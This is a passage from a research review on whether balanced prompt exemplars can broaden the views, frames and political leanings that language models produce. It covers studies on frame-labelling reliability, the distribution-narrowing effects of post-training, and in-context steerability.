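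The study's other conditions fit the same reading. Across all ten, harm and refusal correlate at −0.99. Every condition that brought harm below 0.3 had a refusal score of at least 1.4, and those that kept the model answering lowered harm by 0.2 at most. A model may well be right to refuse to finish a sentence that invites an insult. But someone who wants a wider range of views on immigration needs an essay, and a prompt that produced a lecture on stereotypes instead would count as a success if only harm were measured.

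BBQ may have a similar problem. With one exemplar, all three models that Raj and colleagues tested (the others were Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.5-27B) had a bias score of exactly zero, both on questions that the text answers and on those that it doesn't. A model that always chose "not enough information" would also score zero, but it would be wrong on every question that the text answers. The models' accuracy on those questions would show whether they were doing this.

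The effect of the exemplar, a single worked response about women leaders, also varied widely between tests. On CrowS-Pairs, the model chooses between a more and a less stereotyped sentence, and ideally prefers the more stereotyped one 50% of the time. Llama 3.1 8B started at 65.2%. The instruction alone brought it to 49.7%, but adding the exemplar reversed its original preference and took it to 20.9%, further from 50% than where it started. The other two models overshot in the same way. On WinoBias, which tests how models interpret pronouns, neither version of SHOW changed Llama's bias.

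Llama 3.1 8B never refused in a larger open-ended test, so refusal cannot explain the results. The model wrote 6,000 continuations in each condition, and a classifier judged how each one portrayed a person from a named group. The table gives the percentage of negative portrayals after openings about how others saw the person, such as "The woman was thought of as".

| Group | Unmodified model | SHOW, instruction only | SHOW, one exemplar |
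|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 34.2 | 1.0 | 5.4 |
| White | 11.8 | 9.0 | 12.6 |
| Gay | 34.2 | 2.6 | 3.6 |
| Straight | 36.0 | 17.6 | 27.0 |
| Men | 6.0 | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Women | 3.4 | 2.8 | 7.6 |

Negative portrayals of Black and gay people became rare, but the average gap between paired groups didn't shrink. It was 8.9 points for the unmodified model, 9.0 with the instruction and 10.5 with the exemplar. Most of the gap now ran the other way, with straight people faring far worse than gay people. Over the whole test, which also included openings about people's jobs, the share of positive portrayals rose from 46% to 74% with the instruction and 78% with the exemplar. In one case, the unmodified model described a woman whom villagers saw as a witch, while the SHOW version described a brilliant musician who had devoted her life to composing symphonies. Text that praises nearly everyone is less hurtful,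 but its sentiment is more uniform, much like the model-written book reviews that were positive for every book.

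## Does balancing work for topic frames in open-ended writing?

No study seems to have given a model exemplars balanced by topic frame and then counted the frames in its writing. Several experiments on news articles, summaries and stories are similar in some respects and allow a rough guess at the result.

### Building a frame-balanced set

The user first needs a list of frames. The most widely used is the Policy Frames Codebook, which the political scientist Amber Boydstun and colleagues introduced in 2014. It has 14 general frames and a category for everything else. *Generalizability of Media Frames* (Daffara, Dattawad and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the categories with US headlines about immigration, and the table paraphrases those headlines.

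| Frame | Headline with that label |
|---|---|
| Economic | A society gives immigrants interest-free loans |
| Capacity and resources | Immigrants take jobs from Americans |
| Morality | Undocumented workers say they haven't come to "steal" |
| Fairness and equality | A strict immigration law unfairly targets Hispanic people |
| Legality, constitutionality and jurisprudence | The House votes to abolish the immigration agency |
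| Crime and punishment | Two people face charges over deaths in a truck |
| Security and defence | A decision on refugees is overdue |
| Health and safety | Drug violence in Colombia leads to an exodus |
| Quality of life | Big money, cheap labour |
| Cultural identity | An Irish enclave learns a new language |
| Public opinion | Evangelicals feel pressure to take sides |
| Political | A claim that millions of non-citizens voted is wrong |
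| Policy prescription and evaluation | The president stalls on a promise to end a visa programme |
| External regulation and reputation | An "international village" gets a hostile reception |
| Other | The US is under pressure to carry a bigger load |

Some of these labels are surprising. The headline about jobs is labelled capacity and resources, though most readers would probably call it economic. The list also has no humanitarian frame, and morality, fairness and quality of life each cover only part of what it would include. A user should write down what each frame includes before labelling.

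The alternative is a list of frames made for one issue. Kunjar, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Computational frame analysis revisited*, drew up their own frames for news about the 2022 mpox epidemic because some of the frames they saw didn't fit any general list. An issue-specific list captures more detail, but its frames need exemplars on the same issue, which models are more likely to copy. An exemplar about an airport runway, for example, can demonstrate an economic frame but not "immigrants as heroes".

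Next, the user labels a pool of candidate texts. Daffara and colleagues paid two annotators to label 300 short news articles, which took 27 hours, or about five and a half minutes per article. At that pace, labeling 40 texts would take three to four hours.

The user then picks one text per frame and matches the texts for length, quality and stance. Suppose the user requests a short opinion on whether asylum seekers should be allowed to work, and the exemplars answer a related question, whether the country should admit more immigrants. These invented candidates cover four frames and are 16 words each.

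| Frame | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Economic | Care homes and farms cannot fill their vacancies, and workers from abroad would take those jobs. | Employers would use the new arrivals to hold down pay in warehouses, kitchens and building sites. |
| Legal | The country has signed treaties on refugees, and its current annual quota may well breach them. | Parliament set the present limit by law, and ministers have no legal power to exceed it. |
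| Security | More legal routes would take customers from smugglers and let officials check everyone before they travel. | Border officers already struggle with background checks, and higher numbers would let more dangerous people through. |
| Humanitarian | Families who have fled a war need somewhere safe to live, and this country has room. | Recruiting nurses abroad leaves patients in poorer countries without care, and some of them will die. |

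Exemplars of equal length keep the model from linking length to a frame, but the model would probably copy that length and write a single sentence of about 16 words.

The user also has to decide whether the range of frames should appear within each answer or across many. If four exemplars each use a different single frame, the model will probably use one frame in its next text too, so the range would appear only across many answers. Someone who wants all four frames in one essay needs exemplars that each cover all four.

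### When frame balance and stance balance conflict

Taking one text from each row gives 16 possible sets, and six of them have two arguments for and two against. These six sets are balanced by frame and by stance, but within each set, a frame appears with only one stance. If the security exemplar argues against immigration and the humanitarian one argues for it, the model may learn to associate each frame with that side. Llama 3 learned a similar association between length and label from prompts whose labels were perfectly balanced.

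Using all eight texts would break the link between frame and stance, but longer exemplar sets can encourage imitation, as the lists of opinions suggested. An untested compromise is to alternate between two sets of four, with every stance reversed in the second. Each frame would then appear with both stances across calls, though not within a single prompt.

The available texts can make the problem worse. Suppose 90% of the humanitarian texts in the pool favour more immigration and 80% of the security texts oppose it. Picking one text at random from each frame would then pair a humanitarian argument for immigration with a security argument against it 72% of the time, and the reverse only 2% of the time. A user who wants a humanitarian argument against immigration has only a tenth of the humanitarian texts to choose from, so the one they pick may be less well written than the other examples.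 Matching for stance can therefore make it harder to match for quality.

Some frames also contain opposing political positions. Daffara and colleagues cite the earlier study of immigration tweets, in which the cultural identity frame leaned only slightly liberal. When its annotators divided the frame in two, texts about immigrants adding to cultural diversity were clearly liberal, and texts about a threat to national cohesion were clearly conservative. A single exemplar for cultural identity will usually express one or the other, so a set can be balanced across all 14 frames and still lean politically. (Whether equal frames are the right goal is a separate question.)

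### Exemplars balanced by political leaning

The experiments with lists of opinions don't test frame balance, because their prompts sort opinions only by stance. Kennedy and colleagues came closer when they had nine models write short summaries of 1,000 news articles. Every prompt contained the same three exemplars, one with left-wing framing, one centrist and one right-wing. Only the instruction varied, asking for a faithful, centrist, left-wing or right-wing summary. Gemini 3 Pro then labelled the results. For six of the models, the table gives the percentage of summaries that had the requested leaning.

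| Model | Left requested | Centre requested | Right requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 95.3 | 92.4 | 83.4 |
| GPT-5 | 88.8 | 93.6 | 60.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.5 | 97.4 | 61.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 64.4 | 95.2 | 52.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 51.9 | 95.2 | 32.4 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 11.8 | 89.4 | 6.8 |

Most of the failures were centrist, although only one in three exemplars was centrist. Qwen 3 produced right-wing framing only 7% of the time when explicitly asked for it, even with a right-wing exemplar in the prompt. The balanced exemplars did not make these models equally able to produce all three leanings. They may still have helped, but every prompt included them, so measuring how much would require a comparison without exemplars.

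The instruction to be faithful is closer to what most users want, since it names no leaning. With it, the five commercial models' summaries matched the source article's leaning only 41 to 44% of the time. Labelling errors are a likelier explanation for this than the models flattening the framing. When Gemini labelled full articles from the same collection, its agreement with the reference labels was only 0.205 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With three equally common labels, that is an accuracy of about 47%, so even a summary that preserved the article's leaning perfectly would often have received the wrong label.

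### Does one text in a frame make another more likely?

Balancing can only work if an exemplar in a given frame makes further text in that frame more probable. Angus and O’Neill (2024), in *Paired Completion*, rely on this effect to classify texts. They place one or two sentences from one side of an issue before a target text x, then do the same with sentences from the other side, and compare the probabilities that a language model gives to x:

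Δ = log P(x | s₁) − log P(x | s₂)

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two sets of opening sentences. If Δ is positive, x is a more natural continuation of s₁ than of s₂. For example, a sentence about dog owners having lower blood pressure should be more probable after "Owning a dog will improve your life" than after a sentence against dogs.

The test used 450 tweets about immigration, with opening sentences that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote from descriptions of 11 frames. The results varied greatly between pairs of frames. The F1 score, which is 1 when a classifier makes no mistakes, was 0.87 for telling threats to public order from threats to national cohesion, but 0.09 for telling victims of global poverty from victims of hardship in general. Some comparisons used very few tweets (the smallest had nine), so the individual scores are unreliable.

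This is moderate evidence that exemplars can raise the probability of a frame, at least when the frames are distinct. Stance alone can't explain the best score, because both frames in that pair portray immigrants as a threat. However, the opening sentences were about the same topic as the target text and all came from one frame, whereas a balanced set mixes several frames. The models also lacked instruction tuning and only scored existing texts, so the experiment doesn't show that a chatbot would write in the frame of its exemplars.

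### Balanced opinions as source material

Yoo and Shin studied longer writing. For each of 31 political topics, they gave seven models ten invented interview statements and asked for news articles. The ratio of left-wing to right-wing statements ranged from 1:9 to 9:1, and the models wrote 10,850 articles. GPT-4o labelled each article as left-leaning, neutral or right-leaning. Its labels agreed almost perfectly with those of two human raters, but the comparison covered only 150 articles about immigration, all written by one model.

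The statements were source material, not exemplars, because they contained people's views on the topic but no finished article. An exemplar for this task would pair ten statements on another topic with a good article based on them.

When five statements came from each side, only 6.5 to 23.9% of the articles were neutral, depending on the model. Most models wrote more left-leaning articles than right-leaning ones. The prompt may partly explain why so few articles were neutral, since it described the model as a journalist with no obligation to be neutral. Yoo and Shin argue that the prompt didn't cause the bias, because the three labels were not equally common and the models differed from one another. But every model received the same prompt, so neither fact rules out an effect. The prompt is a weaker explanation for the lean to the left, because it favoured neither side.

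The supplied opinions strongly affected some models. When GPT-4o had to choose between a left-wing and a right-wing statement with no other context, it chose the left-wing one 98% of the time, yet 47% of its articles leaned right. The ratios were symmetrical overall, so a model that simply followed the majority would have produced about as many articles on each side. A distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 was less affected, and 62% of its articles leaned left. It was also 25 percentage points more likely to side with a left-wing minority than with a right-wing one.

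The models also reversed the speaker's stance in 33 to 38% of quotations, despite instructions not to distort what people said. In GPT-4o's articles, 52% of these reversals turned a right-wing speaker into a left-wing one, so the two directions nearly cancelled out. For the DeepSeek model the figure was 67%, a net shift to the left in more than a tenth of its quotations. Careless quotation therefore explains most of the reversals better than political bias does, though bias evidently plays a part in some models.

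These results give some reason to doubt that balanced exemplars would be enough. Opinions about the topic itself should influence an article more than exemplars about something else, and even those opinions did not reliably produce balance. But an exemplar, unlike a list of opinions, can show a model how to treat each side fairly. Adding one balanced article to Yoo and Shin's prompts would be a simple way to test this.

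Counting frames can also fail to detect the reversed quotations. If a model turns a worker's complaint about low pay into praise for cheap labour, the frame is still economic, so the frame count would be correct even though the article misrepresented the speaker.

### Framing and coverage in summaries

Models can add framing that nobody requested. *Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) examined 15,499 one-sentence summaries of BBC articles by 27 systems, from T5 and GPT-2 to GPT-4. Three OpenAI models voted on whether each summary imposed an interpretation on the story. For example, one person wrote that donkey, water buffalo and goat meat had been sold as burgers and sausages in South Africa, while a model summarizing the same article described a "growing scandal".

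An expert checked 320 of the labels. The expert found framing in 77.8% of the summaries that the models had labelled as framed, and in 16.3% of the others. Pastorino and Moosavi used these figures to correct the rates:

corrected rate = 0.163 + 0.615 × share labelled as framed

By this measure, people framed about 31% of their health and science news summaries and 53% of their political news summaries. Nearly all the more capable models exceeded the human rate on politics, and many exceeded it on health and science. The correction assumes that the voting models make the same errors on human summaries as on generated ones, but the expert checked only generated ones. The labels also don't show which frame a summary used, so a high rate could come from one repeated frame or from many different ones.

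The study is most useful as a warning about choosing exemplars, because a user who treats a model-written summary as neutral may introduce a frame without noticing. It also provides weak evidence that exemplars can reduce framing. Systems trained further on human summaries from the same collection had framing rates about 8 to 19 percentage points lower than their original versions, but that training changes the weights and uses far more examples than a prompt can hold.

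The "forced balanced coverage" condition in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025) is meant to make summaries cover the beginning, middle and end of a text evenly, so it doesn't directly test balance between topic frames. As the model writes, the method multiplies the weight of words from neglected parts by 1.5. It stops once the summary is about as similar to the beginning as to the end.

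The first measure in the table is the percentage of summaries whose sentiment differed from the source's, which the researchers call a framing change. The second is a primacy score, the percentage that were clearly closer to the beginning of the source than to its middle. Lower is better for both.

| Model and source | Sentiment changed, baseline | Sentiment changed, forced | Primacy, baseline | Primacy, forced |
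|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, product reviews | 14.9 | 21.0 | 7.4 | 17.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, news interviews | 22.1 | 26.2 | 5.1 | 19.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, product reviews | 14.5 | 15.6 | 7.0 | 19.5 |
| Llama 3 8B, news interviews | 21.9 | 23.8 | 4.0 | 18.1 |
| Phi-3-mini, product reviews | 34.5 | 31.5 | 5.4 | 7.6 |
| Phi-3-mini, news interviews | 26.2 | 29.9 | 4.9 | 11.8 |

Forced coverage increased changes of sentiment in five of the six cases. It was meant to lower the primacy score but raised it in all six, perhaps partly because the method compares the beginning with the end, while the score compares the beginning with the middle.

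The baseline may also be unreliable. The primacy score rose above it in 89 of the 90 combinations of 15 methods, three models and two kinds of text. Even a prompt telling the model to cover the whole text more than tripled the score for Llama 3 8B on product reviews. Something else, such as the length of the summaries, may have differed between the baseline and the other conditions. The safest conclusion is that this study provides no support for forced coverage, and it provides almost no evidence about topic frames.

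### Writing in a named frame on request

A model may leave out a frame because it can't write in it or because it doesn't do so by default. Asghari and Nenno (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Socio-Political Frames in Language Models*, provide some evidence on this. They gave five models only the name of a frame, such as "strict father" or "us vs. them", and asked for short texts that evoked it. Two annotators judged about 300 texts, and a third settled disagreements.

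GPT-4 evoked the right frame in 27 of 30 texts, and the four smaller models, each with 6 or 7 billion parameters, did so in 55 to 78%. Much of the difficulty came from tasks that asked for a passage from the Bible or a science-fiction story. When the models could write an original story, GPT-4 succeeded 10 of 10 times and the smaller models between 16 and 19 of 20 times.

These are broad worldviews, not policy frames, and a story about a stern father is easier to write than a legal argument about asylum. Still, models from 2023 and 2024 wrote in them without exemplars or even a definition, and current models can almost certainly write about immigration in a humanitarian or legal frame when asked. So when a frame is missing, it is usually because the model doesn't use it by default, and an exemplar only has to make the model use an ability it already has.

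The results on political leaning suggest an exception for small models. Qwen 3 14B rarely produced left-wing or right-wing summaries, even with both an instruction and an exemplar. Kennedy and colleagues suggest that cautious safety training may cause such centrist output. If so, a model could be capable of writing partisan summaries but trained to avoid them, and a balanced exemplar set would have to overcome that training.

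### How reliably models label frames

A user may want a model to label the candidate texts, and will probably need one to label the output when testing a balanced set on hundreds of essays. Daffara and colleagues gave GPT-4o the list of 15 categories and the annotation guidelines. It chose the correct main frame for 46% of US news articles, compared with 21% for always guessing the most common frame. A much smaller model trained on 21,751 labelled articles reached 67%. On Brazilian news, GPT-4o did better than the trained model, at 59%, but an answer counted as correct there if it matched either of two annotators.

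People also find the task hard. In the Brazilian articles, the annotators confused crime with legality, fairness with quality of life, and policy with economics. On the US articles, GPT-4o tended to be less accurate on frames that human annotators also disagreed about, which suggests that vague definitions cause some of the errors. Choosing between four clearly defined frames should be easier than choosing between 15.

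Kunjar and colleagues found that trained human coders consistently outperformed GPT and Claude models at recognising frames in mpox news, and that smaller language models sometimes outperformed them too. A model that can write in a frame can't always recognise it. In Asghari and Nenno's tests, Llama-2-7B evoked the right frame in 18 of 20 original stories, but it also detected a "nurturing parent" frame in 62% of texts meant to evoke something else. The newer Llama-3-70B did so in 15%.

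Labelling errors are a far more serious problem when measuring the results than when building an exemplar set, where a user can read four texts and correct the labels. Suppose a labeller is right 67% of the time and spreads its errors evenly over the other three frames. The table applies this to Model A, the invented model from earlier that overuses the economic frame.

| Frame | True share (%) | Measured share (%) |
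|---|---|---|
| Economic | 70 | 50 |
| Legal | 20 | 22 |
| Security | 8 | 15 |
| Humanitarian | 2 | 12 |

The total variation distance from an equal split falls from 0.45 to 0.25, although the essays haven't changed. The humanitarian frame appears to be in one essay out of eight, when it is actually almost absent. The same errors would hide 44% of any real improvement from balanced exemplars. Errors that favour one frame would have a different effect. The Brazilian study's annotators tended to choose general frames such as economic when no specific one fitted, and a model that labelled essays this way would exaggerate Model A's skew.

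Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often such errors lead to false conclusions. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 models and used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. The best models led to a wrong conclusion in about 31% of cases. When models classified frames and ideology, the risk exceeded 65% with some combinations of model and prompt. Prompt wording explained less than 1% of the variation in risk, so a more careful instruction is unlikely to solve the problem.

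With 100 human labels and no model labels, the false positive rate was only around 10%. A first test of frame-balanced exemplars would therefore be more trustworthy if people read 50 essays written with them and 50 without than if a model labeled thousands. But a test that small would detect only large effects. If a frame appeared in about half the essays, its share would have to change by roughly 20 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant.

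## Can post-trained models still learn a spread of views from exemplars?

A balanced set of exemplars can only work if the model still responds to it. Most people use post-trained models. Post-training makes models more helpful but can narrow their output, as the uniformly positive book reviews suggested. It could also weaken the effect of exemplars in two ways. It may make the default answer so likely that a few exemplars barely shift it, or it may make the model worse at adjusting to exemplars in general. Adding more exemplars could solve the first problem but probably not the second.

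### How a small preference becomes a near-certain answer

Developers often show people pairs of answers and ask which they prefer. They train a reward model to predict these choices by giving each answer a score, then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. A penalty keeps the model close to its earlier version, called the reference model. The training maximises:

expected reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

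Here π is the trained model's distribution over answers, π_ref is the reference model's, and KL is a measure of how far apart they are. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. For a prompt x, the policy (the distribution over answers) that maximises this quantity is:

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The reward for answer y is r(x, y), and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Because β is usually well below 1, dividing by it magnifies any difference in reward.

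*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) applies this to a divided population. Suppose 80% of people prefer answer A to answer B. A standard reward model then scores them so that exp(r_A − r_B) = 0.8/0.2 = 4. If the reference model finds both answers equally likely, the trained model's odds in favour of A are 4^(1/β). With β = 0.1, the odds are 4¹⁰, or about a million to one. The model therefore gives the majority's answer 99.9999% of the time.

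Even a slim majority can take over. The table applies the same formula to other cases, again with a reference model that is undecided.

| People who prefer A | Model's share for A, β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | over 99.9999% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

Slocum and colleagues report that developers typically set the penalty weight β between 0.01 and 0.1. They propose splitting the penalty into two parts, one that rewards variety and one that keeps the model close to the reference model, so that developers can set each separately. In principle, the output can then preserve an 80/20 split among people. But a compromise worked best, because the most varied settings lowered quality and some disagreement in preference data is only noise.

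The formula describes the best possible result of training, which a real model may never reach. It also doesn't predict how the model will respond to exemplars. Suppose each exemplar is four times as likely to come from a supporter of B as from a supporter of A. A model that followed Bayes' rule would need ten of them to move from million-to-one odds in favor of A back to even odds. By this calculation, enough exemplars can shift even a strong default, provided that post-training leaves the model able to learn from them.

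### Eliciting a skill or overriding a prior

In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) distinguish two uses of exemplars. One is capability elicitation, where exemplars show the model which existing skill to apply, such as translation, and the task usually has a correct answer. The other is in-context steerability, where the model must move away from its prior when the prompt calls for it. For example, to predict a particular person's next survey answer from their earlier ones, the model has to abandon its general expectations about people. Using an exemplar to bring out a neglected view probably depends on both, because models can already write in most frames but would have to change how often they use them.

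The researchers collected more than 90 tasks that require steerability, including individuals' survey answers and random draws from unknown distributions. They compared Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning. To be fair to the instruction-tuned versions, they tried three prompt formats on each and kept the best result.

| Measure | Comparisons | Worse after tuning | No clear change | Better after tuning |
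|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on steerability tasks | 76 | 35 | 33 | 7 |
| Loss on free-text steerability tasks | 144 | 117 | 25 | 2 |
| Accuracy on general capability tasks | 24 | 2 | 13 | 8 |

(The first and last rows each leave one comparison unaccounted for, as in the paper.) Instruction tuning therefore did little harm when exemplars only had to elicit a skill, but it often did harm when the exemplars had to override a prior. Two of the seven improvements were in predicting which chatbot answers a person would prefer, a task close to what post-training teaches.

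When Gemma predicted people's answers to the World Values Survey from up to 21 of their earlier answers, instruction tuning lowered its accuracy only from 42.1% to 40.4%, but raised its loss from 1.50 to 4.10. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's real answer, so the typical probability fell from about 22% to under 2%. The tuned model could still guess the most likely answer nearly as well, but it gave almost no probability to the others, which are needed for a spread of views. Llama's loss rose much less, from 1.57 to 1.76, so the damage seems to depend on how a developer carries out post-training.

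These figures don't fully distinguish a strong prior from a reduced ability to learn. They average over different numbers of exemplars, so a model that began with an overconfident prior could score badly on average even if it learned normally from each exemplar. Sorensen and colleagues list very strong priors and too much training on tasks with a single right answer as possible causes.

### Training a model to adjust

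The proposed remedy, Spectrum Tuning, starts from the model as it was before instruction tuning. Each training sequence describes a source of data, such as one person's survey answers, and then lists many outputs from that source in random order. The model learns to predict the outputs but not the description or the questions. It must predict the first output from the description alone, so it does best by spreading its probability over all the plausible answers. It then does best by adjusting its later predictions to the outputs it has already seen. A fifth of the sequences leave out the description.

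On sources that were new to the model, Spectrum Tuning gave a lower loss than pretraining alone in 14 of 15 multiple-choice comparisons. Accuracy was similar in ten, better in three and worse in two. Most free-text results were also similar, so the method mainly preserves the pretrained model's steerability while making the model easier to use.

In another test, the models produced 100 answers to each of 22 requests that have many valid answers. The table shows the average number of distinct valid answers.

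| Version | Description only | Three exemplars only | Description and three exemplars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 5.8 | 37.2 | 44.2 |
| Instruction-tuned | 11.7 | 21.5 | 20.7 |
| Spectrum-tuned | 36.7 | 42.1 | 49.2 |

Adding three exemplars to the description nearly doubled the number of different valid answers from the instruction-tuned models. Over 70% of their answers were already valid without exemplars, so a drop in invalid answers probably doesn't explain the whole gain. This is good evidence that exemplars can widen a post-trained model's output, although the test counted different strings of text rather than different views. The pretrained models gained much more, but largely because they seldom gave a valid answer without exemplars.

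Spectrum Tuning also more than doubled the number of distinct answers from models that had already been instruction-tuned, to 45.2 with a description and three exemplars, so instruction tuning had not permanently removed their ability to give varied answers. However, spectrum-tuned models generally did worse than instruction-tuned ones on standard capability tests, and often ignored requests such as "in five words". The doctoral thesis *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models* (2025) builds on the method to predict individuals' subjective judgments, with state-of-the-art results.

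### Losing the other side of a disagreement

In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) traced how steerability declines during training. They used everyday scenarios with two possible actions, one for each side of a cultural value such as individualism versus collectivism. For each of six values, they trained two copies of each model (GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4), one to favour each side, and saved versions during training.

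The prompts steered the models with instructions rather than exemplars, so the results are only indirect evidence about exemplars. For example, a prompt might tell the model to put individual autonomy first, even if that conflicted with what it would otherwise recommend.

At first, the models could follow either side on request. With more training, they increasingly chose the trained side regardless of the prompt, even in scenarios about work and family that the researchers had kept out of the training data. Models trained with a weaker penalty for diverging from the reference model lost more of their ability to follow either side, as one would expect if training pressure was the cause.

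A model might fail because it won't give the requested answer or because it can't tell which answer that is. To distinguish these, the researchers asked the models which of two actions expressed a given side. Their ability to recognise the other side declined at a similar rate. Recognition also failed on most of the questions where steering failed, and refusal explained only a small share of the failures.

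They then trained the most one-sided Llama models on recognition questions about both sides. Recognition and steerability each rose from near zero to over 90% on new questions, while the models mostly kept the trained side as their default. This shows that a model can keep a strong default and still take the other side when asked. It doesn't prove that lost recognition caused the lost steerability, because the two kinds of prompt had similar wording, so some of the improvement may have carried over.

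Exemplars may depend even more than instructions do on the model's ability to recognize views. An instruction names the desired view, but the model usually has to infer it from an exemplar. A model that can't tell a collectivist answer from an individualist one will presumably learn little from a collectivist exemplar. Labeling each exemplar with its view might avoid this problem, or even teach the model in context to recognize views, but the study didn't test this.

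The training here was deliberately one-sided, while commercial post-training combines many aims, so the loss of steerability in ordinary chatbots is probably smaller. Steerability lasted longer in free-form writing than in multiple-choice tests. Some models that no longer chose the other side's action could still argue for it, although that ability also declined with further training. Multiple-choice tests may therefore underestimate how well exemplars can steer an essay.

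Dierking and colleagues also propose a training goal that includes a target mix of perspectives. In theory, the best policy under this goal changes how often each perspective appears but not the choice of answers within it. In a preliminary test on a Llama 3 model, they increased reward on one value while moving the mix of views on another closer to its target.

### Exemplars that state the spread

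A user can also include a group's distribution of answers in the exemplars. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, asked five post-trained models to reproduce how groups such as Democrats or women answered survey questions. One version of the prompt only named the group. The few-shot version also gave the five most similar questions, each with the group's real distribution of answers. Error was measured by total variation distance, where 0 is a perfect match.

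When the models wrote out a sequence of 30 answers, the exemplars significantly reduced the error for every model except GPT-3.5. They also reduced stereotyping. Models told only to answer as Democrats rated a book "very likely to read" 25% of the time, compared with 12% for real Democrats. With exemplars, the gap was much smaller.

Post-trained models can therefore learn about a spread of views from exemplars, but whether they can produce it depends on how they give their answers. The table shows the average error for three models across both versions of the prompt.

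| Model | States percentages | Writes 30 answers | Probability of each option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 | not reported |
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 |

Splitting the answers equally among the options would give an error of 0.363. Models easily beat this when they stated percentages or wrote 30 answers in a row, even though a random sample of 30 from the true distribution would itself have an error of 0.115. But the probabilities they gave to each option were less accurate than an equal split. Those probabilities determine the spread of answers a user would get by asking the same question in many separate conversations. Meister and colleagues found the same problem in a simpler test, in which models that were told a coin's bias still didn't produce heads with that probability.

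Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, show that post-training widens this gap between estimating a distribution and reproducing it. They tested three open models before and after post-training on 59 survey questions about the economy. When the models answered as individual participants, the versions from before post-training came closer to the real distribution in every case. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, the error rose from 0.274 to 0.427 after post-training. When the models estimated the percentages directly, the post-trained version did better, with an error of 0.185 against 0.223. The study used no exemplars, but it suggests that a post-trained model often has information about views that its own answers leave out.

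### Exemplars of people who disagree

*Bridging the Gap* (Muscato, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether exemplars help models predict how people will disagree about a text, such as whether a tweet is hateful. The study used four instruction-tuned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and three datasets in which several annotators had labelled each text. In one test, the models estimated the share of annotators who would choose each label.

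Adding exemplars mostly made the best results worse. Cross-entropy (lower is better) rose from 0.52 to 0.97 on tweets about Brexit and from 0.32 to 1.25 on a collection of offensive language. It fell slightly, from 0.42 to 0.39, on abusive conversations with chatbots. The models tended to repeat a few stock estimates, such as 90% to 10%, or to predict that all annotators would agree. Choosing exemplars on which people had disagreed strongly gave inconsistent results. However, each prompt contained only two exemplars, one per label, so these results don't show what a larger set could do.

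Predicting one person at a time seems to work better. Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* that in-context learning could predict individual annotators' labels effectively, and that combining those predictions gave a competitive estimate of the whole spread of labels. This supports redrawing exemplars for each call, since each prompt then has to convey only one consistent viewpoint.

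What the exemplars demonstrate also matters. Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Pluralism*, gave models a profile of values, such as high care and low authority, and measured how often they picked the response that fitted it best. In their main method, few-shot comparative regression, the model sees five exemplars with scores and then scores all the responses on each value. A separate calculation picks the response closest to the profile. They compared this with a simpler method in which the model sees the profile and chooses directly, with or without five exemplars of correct choices. The figures are percentages of correct choices.

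| Dataset and model | Scoring, no exemplars | Scoring, five exemplars | Choosing, no exemplars | Choosing, five exemplars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral questions, Llama 3.2 3B | 53.2 | 55.1 | 50.1 | 49.4 |
| Moral questions, Mistral 7B | 55.8 | 56.2 | 54.1 | 53.7 |
| Chatbot answers, Llama 3.2 3B | 54.4 | 55.2 | 51.1 | 48.5 |
| Chatbot answers, Mistral 7B | 55.3 | 56.0 | 51.4 | 51.7 |

The two methods used different sets of profiles, so their results can't be compared directly, but the effect of exemplars within each method can. Exemplars improved scoring by 0.4 to 1.9 points but gave no consistent benefit when the model had to choose. A scored exemplar shows what counts as high or low on a value, whereas an exemplar of a correct choice leaves the model to infer why it was correct. The gains are small, and both models are small. *Towards Low-Resource Alignment to Diverse Perspectives with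 Sparse Feedback* (Luo, Dahan and Zhu) reports that model steering consistently beat few-shot prompting with only 50 annotated samples, so exemplars may not be the best use of a small amount of data.

### When enough exemplars override a prior

Researchers often test whether exemplars can override a prior by reversing the labels, for example by marking every positive review "negative". A model that fully follows the exemplars will reverse its own labels. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) found that this ability emerged as models got larger. With reversed labels, GPT-3 models' accuracy on the original labels fell to chance but no lower, so the exemplars cancelled the prior without overriding it. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports that instruction tuning had weakened the ability, and that further training with arbitrary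 symbols as labels restored it. This recovery, like the results from Spectrum Tuning and the recognition training, suggests that post-training mostly suppresses steerability rather than destroying it.

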